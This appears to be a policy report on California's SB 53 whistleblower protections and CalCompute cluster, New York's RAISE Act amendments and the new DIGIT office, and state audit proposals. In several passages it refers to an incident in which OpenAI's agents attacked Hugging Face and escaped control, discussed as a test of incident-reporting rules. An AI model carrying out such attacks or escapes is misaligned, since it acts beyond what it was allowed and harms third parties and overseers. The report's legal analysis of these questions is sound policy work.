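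It is not entirely clear what compensation a whistleblower could get. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a right to sue for a court order, in addition to any remedies under existing law. Luskin complained that the chapter does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that companies can still require employees to take disputes to private arbitration. LawAI assumes that damages would be available.

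The uncertainty matters most for an employee who reported a danger that broke no law, since section 1102.5 would not apply. If the company fired her, she could probably sue for wrongful discharge, a claim that judges created for dismissals that violate public policy. California courts require that policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation, and SB 53 now provides a statutory one. But this claim would not help her if the company demoted her instead.

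The Attorney General cannot seek SB 53's $1 million penalty for retaliation. LawAI puts the Labor Code penalty at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The employee's own lawsuit is therefore the main deterrent for a large company, and it matters even more at smaller frontier developers, which are exempt from SB 53's penalties.

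A retaliation case could also expose a developer's safety practices. A court would have to examine the danger the employee reported to decide whether she had reasonable cause, and her lawyers could demand test results and internal messages. Chilson feared something similar when he called the board briefings a "discovery goldmine". But she could win by showing that her belief was reasonable, even if mistaken, so her victory would not prove that the model was dangerous. Someone harmed by the model would still have to prove a separate case.

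### Three people who learn of the same danger

Suppose a large frontier developer is about to release a model that, in internal tests, gave expert-level help with making nerve gas. The company's framework permits the release, and the company has broken no law. Three people have seen the results and think the model could help someone kill hundreds of people.

The risk evaluator ran the tests as an employee, so she is a covered employee. SB 53 protects her if she reports the results to her manager or the Attorney General, provided her belief is reasonable. Nothing in the chapter expressly protects her if she gives the results to a newspaper.

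The product engineer builds the chatbot's payment page. SB 53 probably does not protect him if he reports the danger, because his job has nothing to do with critical safety incidents. It is unclear exactly who counts as a "covered employee". LawAI argues that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since the chapter counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents, but even that reading would exclude a payments engineer. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect him either, because the planned release is lawful.

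An employee who is not a "covered employee" under SB 53 is still protected if the developer's framework promises an outside safety test before release and he reports that the company skipped it. Breaking that promise violates SB 53, and Labor Code section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation to a superior or a government agency, including Cal OES. SB 53 expressly preserves this protection for employees who are not covered. A developer's framework therefore affects what its ordinary staff can safely report, and a vague framework leaves them fewer violations to report.

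The contractor is a freelance red-teamer whom the developer has hired for six weeks to attack a model and find its weaknesses. She may understand the danger as well as the evaluator does, but both SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect only employees. Ganz and Koch warn in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that developers can use non-disclosure agreements to stop outside evaluators from taking their concerns to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board. Federal trade secret law protects contractors who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to the government, but this release violates no law.

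For a contractor who tests a developer's AI models, the best argument is that she is legally an employee, whatever the wording of her contract. For most purposes, the Labor Code treats a worker as an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. An AI developer might struggle to show that testing its own models is outside its usual business. But the code has many exceptions, and the argument would be much weaker if she worked for an independent testing firm that the developer had hired.

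### How the protection shrank

SB 1047 would have covered contractors. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo supported the bill partly for its whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). After leaving the company, he publicly alleged a breach of its internal safety protocols. SB 53 would protect an OpenAI employee who reported a breach of the company's published framework to the state, but its new chapter would not protect an employee who went to the press.

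An early draft of SB 53 would have protected a similarly broad group. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an archived copy of that draft, defines "employee" to include corporate officers as well as some contractors and unpaid advisers. The drafters seem to have copied part of this definition from SB 1047, because it refers to "covered models", a term from the older bill that the draft never defines.

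| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, March 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report a danger | Employees, officers, and contractors and advisers who worked on the risk | Employees, officers, and contractors and advisers who worked on the risk | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| How serious the danger had to be | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | Death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
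| What misconduct they could report | Breaches of the bill's safety duties | False or misleading statements about managing the danger | Any violation of SB 53's transparency rules |
| Where they could report it outside the company | The Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | The Attorney General or federal authorities | The Attorney General or federal authorities |

The March draft of SB 53 protected all employees, as well as contractors and advisers involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing" risk. The final law drops contractors and advisers, and it uses nearly the same words to limit which employees qualify.

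Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, traced the narrowing to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025. Legislators could easily have missed the new limit on which employees are protected, because the analysis for the Assembly floor vote (California Legislature, 2025) lists the removal of contractors among the recent changes but omits that limit. Its summary still describes protection for "an employee" who reports a critical risk, which was the older wording.

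Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a violation that has hurt nobody, or a catastrophic danger that has yet to materialise. The San Francisco Public Press also reported that the law protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe, but this is largely a misreading. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but in the whistleblower chapter the definition of such incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported the bill, told the newspaper that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a risk might do. The law requires only reasonable cause, but few employees could confidently estimate whether a new danger threatened 20 people or 60.

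The final law is also broader than the early draft in some ways. It has a lower casualty threshold, lets employees report any violation of the transparency rules, and bans contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting. These changes help people who work on safety, but most other employees and all contractors lost the early draft's protection for reporting dangers.

### The supporters' reply

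Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended limiting protection to a narrower group in comments to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them "might take advantage of this in an unfair way to the companies". The sponsors had tried to protect the public while respecting the companies' concerns about trade secrets and being dragged into public disputes.

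Protecting developers' secrets is a reason to limit where people can take information, and SB 53 already does this by not protecting leaks to the press. It is a weaker reason to exclude contractors who test models for catastrophic risks from whistleblower protection, because the developer has already trusted them with its secrets and a confidential report to the Attorney General would not make those secrets public.

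Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects people who report unsafe practices that may be legal. The protection was new for California's AI companies, but San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* notes that federal laws already provide it for aviation, car and railway workers, including contractors, and that a California law does so for health care. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments. His spokesman told the newspaper that they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

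### Use of the law, and proposals to widen it

There is no public count of employees who have reported a danger or violation under the chapter since it took effect in January 2026. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General does not have to publish anonymised information about them until 2027. A retaliation lawsuit would normally be public, but a dispute that went to arbitration might not be.

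Even a well-founded report may achieve little. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if the developer has broken no law. Bonta's public nuisance claim against OpenAI may offer a way to act in such cases, if the courts accept it. Ganz and Koch report that in a survey of employees at frontier AI companies by Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, no respondent was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns. After the survey, the Attorney General's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

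The recommendations of November 2026 would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Covering contractors would mostly restore what the Legislature cut from the bill after the Senate passed it without opposition. Covering former employees would go further, since the March 2025 draft did not mention them. Both changes would allow more people to sue over retaliation, but neither would regulate how developers build their models or make them liable for harm the models cause.

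Supporters of the ratchet claim could argue that the existing whistleblower chapter made it easier to extend protection to more people. But Wiener, the legislator with the most obvious interest in doing so, said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53.

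## CalCompute, the public computing cluster

SB 53 also provides for the planning of CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud service meant to widen access to the expensive computing power that AI research needs. The Legislature carried the idea over from SB 1047 with little change. As of November 2026, the state did not appear to have funded it.

### What the law creates

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, provides for a consortium to write a framework for creating the CalCompute cluster. The consortium would in effect be a temporary committee within the Government Operations Agency. It would not build anything, and it would dissolve as soon as the Legislature received its report. The UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group that wants the state to build the cluster, writes that CalCompute "is established in statute", which could give the impression that the bill set up the cluster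 itself.

The CalCompute section of SB 53, including the requirement to create the consortium, takes effect only if the Legislature appropriates funds for it in a budget act or another measure. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but without an appropriation there would be no consortium to write it, and missing the deadline would not violate the law.

The coalition lists three things that must happen before anyone can build CalCompute: an appropriation, the appointment of the members, and the report. The Legislature would also have to vote money for the cluster itself, and it could decide not to after reading the report.

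The consortium would have 14 unpaid members, with their expenses reimbursed. The Secretary of Government Operations would choose eight of them: four from universities, other research institutions and national laboratories, and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose three representatives of labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose three people from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The secretary works for the governor, so the governor's administration would choose most of the members. AI companies would have no reserved seats, though the secretary could choose experts who work for them.

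SB 53 leaves most of the design to the consortium, but it requires a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and help people use it. Giving researchers vouchers for Amazon's or Google's cloud would not qualify. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California "to the extent possible", but the bill does not require that it end up there. If the university hosts CalCompute, the university may accept private donations for it.

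The report would have to estimate what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain, suggest where the money could come from, and describe any proposed deals with technology companies. It would also recommend how to decide which users and projects get computing time. SB 53 therefore doesn't guarantee computing time for any particular start-up or university laboratory.

The California Legislature's summary of SB 1047 describes the same consortium in the same agency, with a report due a year earlier, on 1 January 2026. That plan also depended on an appropriation, but the money could come only through a budget act. The larger difference is that SB 1047 would have given the agency regulatory powers over AI developers, which SB 53 left out.

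### The case that CalCompute is separate from regulation

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls CalCompute "secondary to the regulatory portions" of SB 53 and sees it as a sign that the state wants to spread access to powerful computing beyond the largest firms. The coalition says Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the global cloud market, which prices out many universities and start-ups. After SB 1047 was vetoed, the CalMatters opinion piece *If California actually wants to lead on AI* urged lawmakers not to let CalCompute disappear with the rest of the bill.

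The CalCompute section imposes no duty on AI developers and gives the consortium no power to inspect them or set standards for them. The Legislature could have passed it as a separate bill, and could repeal it without changing developers' obligations.

Governments have also paid for public computing without regulating frontier developers. The federal government runs a pilot National AI Research Resource but has no comprehensive AI law. New York has Empire AI, a university consortium that the coalition values at $400 million. The state launched it in 2024, a year before its legislature passed the RAISE Act.

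A cluster on the scale of the federal pilot would not let researchers keep up with the large developers either. The coalition puts the pilot's capacity at about 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that speed, reaching SB 53's frontier-model threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 307 days with every chip working on a single job. Researchers could still use such a cluster to train smaller models or study existing ones.

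### The case that it gives the state a foothold

An opponent could answer that the first premise of the ratchet claim is about institutions, and that a public cluster would be a lasting institution even though the consortium is not. The state would need permanent staff who understand how large models are trained. It could then ask them to check developers' claims, which would make stricter regulation cheaper to run.

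Outside auditors might also use the cluster. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a company's models. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used them on a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating. With time on a public cluster, METR might have analysed the evidence with an openly available model and depended less on OpenAI. But it could not have run OpenAI's closed models there unless the company shared their weights.

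A working cluster would also give some people a reason to defend it, including researchers, start-ups and the unions whose members ran it. But their main interest would be computing time. A start-up that trained its models on CalCompute might well oppose extending SB 53 to smaller developers, and a university that took donations from AI companies to run the cluster might be reluctant to criticize them.

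The beginnings of such a group already exist. The UC CalCompute Coalition publishes research for the future report, nominates people for the consortium and follows the state budget. Its partners include Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, and the Economic Security Project. Both supported SB 1047, so the campaigns for regulation and for public computing overlap. But both wanted regulation before SB 53 existed, so their support for it did not come from CalCompute.

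The UC CalCompute Coalition's arguments for the cluster also have little to do with SB 1047's duties. Its opinion pieces cite commercial data centers becoming military targets in the 2026 Iran conflict, the federal government's break with Anthropic, and Los Angeles agencies that cannot see each other's records on veterans in the justice system. California could act on all three concerns without asking AI developers to do more about safety.

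### Progress by November 2026

In March 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition listed both the appropriation and the appointments as pending. In May it still reported that the Legislature had provided no money.

The budget papers from that spring are consistent with this account. The California State Assembly's *Agenda* (2026), for a budget subcommittee hearing on 28 April, includes requests from the Government Operations Agency for education programs and a civil rights office, but none for CalCompute. It does include a request for another part of SB 53. The Department of Technology asked for one permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants to write the yearly recommendations the law requires on its definitions.

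That hearing took place before the Legislature passed the final 2026–27 budget. The budget included some AI spending, such as $560,000 to help procurement staff with work that includes buying generative AI, according to StateScoop. No money for CalCompute is known to have followed the hearing, and no consortium appointments or meetings appear to be public.

In August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in a list of reports owed to the Legislature, showed the CalCompute framework as due on 1 January 2027 and not yet filed. The entry records the deadline in the statute and does not mean that anybody was working on the report.

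A private non-profit has added to the confusion by calling itself CalCompute. It sought donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund for a "framework report" that it described as due to the Legislature. It acknowledges that it is not a government agency. It can send research to legislators, but only the state's consortium can produce the report that SB 53 describes.

CalCompute as SB 53 describes it has no official cost estimate, because producing one is among the consortium's tasks. Similar projects suggest that a serious cluster would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Besides the $400 million for Empire AI, the coalition cites £300 million for Britain's AI Research Resource. Planning would cost far less because the consortium's members are unpaid, so the Legislature could start the consortium with a small appropriation and decide later whether to fund the cluster.

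CalCompute's record so far supports neither side. It has not yet widened anyone's access to computing, and its consortium, which has apparently never met, cannot have helped bring about the stricter proposals of 2026. The Government Operations Agency has regained a role in overseeing AI, but through a different law. Under SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, the agency must certify independent verification organizations by 1 January 2028.

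### A surcharge on audit fees

In November 2026, the expert panel that Newsom had convened proposed that AI companies fund CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees they pay to auditors, according to CalMatters. The press accounts do not give a rate.

SB 53 contains no such link. It requires no audits, so it creates no audit fees, and it does not set aside developers' penalties for CalCompute. Besides an appropriation, it mentions only two possible sources of money: private donations, if the University of California hosts the cluster, and whatever the consortium recommends. The panel's proposed surcharge is the kind of funding recommendation that SB 53 assigns to the consortium.

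The surcharge would tie CalCompute's income to how much developers spend on audits. If six developers each paid auditors $5 million a year and the state added 10 percent, CalCompute would receive $3 million a year. That could pay for the planning and a small staff, but raising what Empire AI cost would take 133 years, and more than 13 years even if the fees were ten times higher. The surcharge might not apply to free API credits like those METR received, unless the law counted them as fees.

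If audits remained voluntary, only developers that chose to be audited would pay the surcharge, which would give them a reason to buy fewer audits. The surcharge makes more sense if audits are compulsory, as the panel recommends. The two policies would then support each other politically, because a legislator who wanted to abolish the audits would also have to find new money for the cluster or explain to its users why it was closing.

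This is the best argument for treating CalCompute as part of a ratchet, because it bears on the fourth premise, that lawmakers do not reverse the steps they have taken. But it would make audits harder to repeal only after the Legislature had decided to require them, and only through a new law. In the example, the extra protection would be slight, since the state could easily replace $3 million a year.

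The surcharge could also distort the audits. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer choose who tests them. If the state also collected a percentage of the fees, it would gain from assigning longer and more expensive evaluations. A fixed annual charge on each large developer would avoid that problem and give CalCompute a steadier income.

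The surcharge may be difficult to pass. California's constitution treats most state charges as taxes, and a law that raises a tax needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The constitution makes an exception for charges that cover the reasonable cost of regulating the businesses that pay them, which could include a fee for licensing auditors. A charge that funds computing time for university researchers would be much harder to fit within that exception.

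CalCompute does not seem to be a priority for the outgoing governor. The governor's announcement of the panel's report, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not list the cluster among its headline proposals.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign, CalMatters reports. In his response to the panel's recommendations, however, he promised to move quickly only on incident reporting and shutdown authority. He takes office on 4 January 2027, three days after the consortium's report is due, and the first regular state budget he can propose begins in July. Unless legislators provide money sooner in a separate bill, which SB 53 allows, the consortium could not start work until about six months after its deadline.

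## New York's RAISE Act and its amendments

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was the second state law on frontier AI. In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, the New York legislature passed a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to replace it with a text based on SB 53. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers less time to report an incident than SB 53 does, and it creates a regulator to administer the law.

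### The bill of June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. BillTrack50 lists 17 senators as sponsors, two of them Republicans. The text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. The bill also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

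The RAISE Act's strictest clause barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. These duties governed developers' conduct and were close to the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, but they began at deployment, while SB 1047's duty began before training.

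"Deploy" included a company's own use of a model for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. So a developer that found its new model too dangerous to sell could not have used it internally to write software.

The June bill did not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and it had no whistleblower section. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among the act's requirements, but the text contains no such requirement. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and could ask a court for an injunction, whether or not the violation hurt anyone. The bill gave injured people no right to sue under it. It imposed both disclosure and conduct duties but did not create liability for harm.

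### How a chapter amendment works

A New York governor can sign or veto a bill like the RAISE Act but cannot rewrite it. Once signed, the bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. If the governor wants changes, she can agree to sign in exchange for legislators' promise to pass a second bill amending the new chapter on agreed terms. Berman and Oberfield (2025) note in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul has actively used this process instead of vetoing bills.

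New York's governor can use the timing of a bill to press for changes to it. By long-standing custom, legislators do not send her a bill until she asks for it, and she can leave a controversial one until the end of the year, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the RAISE Act would have died without a veto if Hochul had not acted by then. Legislators who refused her changes therefore risked having to start again. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, six months after it passed.

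That day Hochul signed the June text, which still had its release ban and $30 million penalties. Bores introduced the chapter amendment in the New York State Assembly (2026) on 6 January. It passed the second chamber on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. But the June text was to take effect 90 days after she signed it. The New York State Bar Association's *BLS EOY Wrap Up 2025* (2026) gives the effective date as March 2026, and 90 days works out to 19 March. The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models therefore seems to have been legally in force for eight days, though nobody appears to have enforced it. The amendment moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

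Legislators could have kept the stricter law by not passing the amendment, since their promise to pass it was not legally binding. But a governor who could not trust them to amend a bill would have had good reason to veto the next one.

### Who pressed for what

Hochul first proposed replacing the entire bill with the exact wording of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That objection fits the release ban, since the bill never defined an unreasonable risk. She also reportedly wanted a flat penalty of $1 million, according to Mondaq's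 *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The $3 million maximum for later violations looks like a concession to the legislators.

Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed to scale the bill back after technology companies lobbied. Gounardes complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in his announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). After the deal, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The companies' most common complaint about SB 53 had been the risk of a patchwork of state laws, and New York addressed much of that complaint by copying the California law.

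Bores and Gounardes accepted California's text as the base and bargained for additions. Press accounts of the talks include little about what AI safety groups asked for, so it is hard to credit any group with a particular clause. Bores said the result went significantly further than SB 53 and prepared the way for more disclosure and further legislation.

The June bill already had almost the same clause as the final deal, letting a developer argue that someone or something else caused the harm. Berman and Oberfield are therefore wrong to credit that clause to Governor Hochul as a softening of liability. Hochul did cut the conduct duties and the penalties.

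### The three versions compared

EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* carries Hochul's announcement of the December deal. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, adds the revenue threshold. The middle column below gives the terms of the deal, which differ from the text she signed.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Terms agreed at signing, December 2025 | Chapter amendment, signed March 2026 |
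|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models; some distilled models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in SB 53: models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties for developers over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | Not in the announced terms, though still in the text Hochul signed | None |
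| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Audits | None | None announced | None; developers describe their use of outside assessors |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None announced | None |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million; injunctions | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
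| Enforcing body | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; the new office imposes the daily fines |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The chapter amendment, published by the New York State Senate (2026), follows SB 53 closely, even listing wildfire forecasting among AI's benefits to New Yorkers in its findings. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. But SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This difference could matter because New York's Attorney General would have a somewhat better case against a vague framework.

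The amendment narrowed the law's coverage in some ways and widened it in others. For example, a start-up with $200 million in revenue that had spent $150 million training a frontier model would have had all the duties in the June bill. Under the final law, as in California, it has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer and faces no penalties. But the amendment also removed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have excluded more and more models as computing became cheaper. The casualty threshold also fell, from 100 people to more than 50.

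New York kept its 72-hour deadline but greatly reduced what a developer has to report. Under the June bill, a developer had to disclose unrequested autonomous behaviour, stolen model weights or a critical failure of its controls if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. The amendment replaced this list with SB 53's four narrower categories, so another attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would raise the same doubts in New York as in California about whether it had to be reported. The June wording would have made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it had nothing to report.

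The amendment cut penalties by 90 percent. A large developer that failed to report two incidents could have owed up to $40 million under the June bill, but would owe at most $4 million under the amendment and $2 million in California. The amendment also removed the Attorney General's express power to seek an injunction. However, it preserves remedies under other laws, and a separate New York statute lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated illegal acts in business.

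The RAISE Act's lack of a whistleblower section matters less because New York's general labor law already protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law also covers the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out, though it does not require companies to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

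### The office in the Department of Financial Services

New York put its regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Alston & Bird point out that this gives the department authority over large AI developers in general, not just those that work in finance. DIGIT receives incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. A developer that wants a different schedule for the summaries needs DIGIT's agreement, whereas in California it can choose a reasonable schedule and inform the state.

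Starting in 2028, the office must also publish an annual report. The report may recommend changes to any part of the act, whereas under SB 53 California's Department of Technology advises only on three definitions.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the developer's contacts, offices and main owners, including anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more if the company is privately held. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes.

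The act gives the office no power to reject a complete statement or to ask whether a model is safe, although the filing requirement resembles a licence. A company that does not file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the costs. The Attorney General might also treat the missing statement as a failure to send a required document, which carries the $1 million penalty. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

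The large frontier developers pay for the office, in shares that the department sets. The statute calls these shares "pro rata" but does not specify whether they depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to put the act into effect, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* on the Ukrainian site Finance.ua. Split equally among eight companies, that would be $1.3 million each. Legislators still have to authorise the spending, but they do not have to find the money elsewhere in the budget, so the office is less exposed to cuts than California's unfunded CalCompute.

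The RAISE Act lets the office adopt regulations to implement it and says the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". It gives three examples of these, which are providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending safety frameworks to the office. The list is open-ended, so the office could perhaps also require reports of escapes that injured nobody. That would restore, without another vote in the legislature, much of what the amendment removed from the definition of an incident. A developer could object that "consider" is weaker than "adopt", or that the legislature chose the definition deliberately.

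The department has tightened its rules before. In 2023 it added independent audits for the largest firms to the cybersecurity regulations it had issued for financial companies in 2017. But it already supervised those companies and had broad powers over them. The RAISE Act refers to reporting and publication, so a rule that required audits or banned a release would be much harder to defend in court. New York's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking in 1987, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on such restrictions. A developer fighting a release ban could point out that the legislature had enacted one and then repealed it.

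The office's delegated power therefore makes it easier to add disclosure duties, but probably not conduct duties. No California agency has that much power under SB 53.

### Preparations for January 2027

Hochul named Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director of DIGIT on 21 September 2026. He is the office's first full-time employee. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that registration would start in November and enforcement in January. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Companies have until 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect, to register.

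The department's guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter to file their summaries of internal risk, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. In preparation for the law, Attorney General Letitia James's office publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September, and she announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

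On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a state research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems independently. More than 80 scientists will take part, using computers from the Empire AI consortium. The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. This gives New York some outside evaluation without requiring developers to hire auditors. But according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot examine an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

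### What New York adds to the argument about a ratchet

New York had a conduct duty in a signed statute and replaced it with California's disclosure rules. That is nearly the reverse of what would best support the ratchet claim, a state copying SB 53 and going beyond it. Hochul presented the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". SB 53 set a ceiling for most of the bill, as the rival prediction would suggest.

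The repeal is also weak evidence against the premise that lawmakers do not reverse their steps. Hochul and the legislators had agreed on it before she signed the act, so nobody had to persuade the legislature to give up a law it expected to keep.

How much SB 53 weakened New York's law depends on what Hochul would have done without it. If she would have signed the June bill with small cuts, New York lost a release ban because of California's law. If she would have vetoed it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York has a frontier AI law because SB 53 gave her a text she could accept. Her objection to vague obligations would have applied to the June bill even without SB 53, so it seems unlikely that she would have signed it with only small cuts. But she could have negotiated a milder law of her own, and the published record does not show what she would have done.

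The case that SB 53 would spread to other states is stronger. California and New York now use the same definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk. New York's legislators could copy these definitions instead of writing and defending new ones, and a trade group welcomed the copying. This fits the first premise of the ratchet claim, because SB 53 made a second law easier to pass.

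The shorter deadline is weaker evidence of escalation than it appears, because Bores and Gounardes had put 72 hours in their bill before SB 53 became law, and SB 1047 had used the same figure in 2024. New York kept the deadline when it switched to California's text. It will still affect California companies, because a developer whose model operates in both states will have to decide within three days whether an incident is reportable, even if California allows 15.

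The regulator is different because the June bill had no office in the Department of Financial Services, no registration, no charges on developers and no rulemaking power. All of these first appeared in the version built on SB 53, and together they bring New York closer to the state board in SB 1047 than California had come by the time Hochul signed the amendment. An opponent of SB 53 could fairly cite this as a case where copying its mild duties left room for a stronger institution around them. But Hochul and the legislators created the office in the same deal that removed the release ban, so the office may have been a concession in exchange for a weaker law rather than a step towards a stricter one.

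By September 2026 Hochul had said she would explore ways to build on the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Spangler reported that the state could look into a "kill switch", which could mean giving the state authority to shut models down or only requiring developers to be able to stop their own. A bill in Congress that summer proposed the second. Either would go well beyond the amendment Hochul had signed six months earlier.

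## Independent audits and other state bills of 2026

Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended RAISE Act requires a developer to let an outsider check its safety work. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, and SB 53 contained a lighter audit clause until September 2025. At a conference in Washington in February 2026, Wiener predicted that audit requirements could eventually return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

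Audits came back sooner than Wiener predicted, though mostly in other states. In July, Illinois made them compulsory and the Massachusetts Senate voted to have outsiders evaluate the models themselves about every four months. Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors in September, with almost four months left in office, but neither requires developers to hire one, and Wiener's prediction for California has yet to come true.

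### Checking promises and checking models

An audit can check whether a developer keeps its own promises or whether it meets a standard set by the state. Suppose a developer's framework promises one test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the test misses most of what the model can do. The developer runs the test, the model passes, and the developer releases the model.

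An auditor who compares the company's conduct with its framework will report full compliance. An auditor who applies a state standard, such as SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, could report that a careful developer would have used a better test. An intermediate rule would require an outside evaluator to test the model and publish the results, but would set no pass mark. The evaluator might well discover the danger, but the company could lawfully keep selling the model.

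These differences matter to the ratchet claim. Checking a company against its own framework is close to a disclosure duty, because the company still decides what to promise. Compulsory testing of models is a conduct duty, even if a bad result has no consequences. An audit against a state standard is furthest from disclosure, because the state has to write the standard first.

### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

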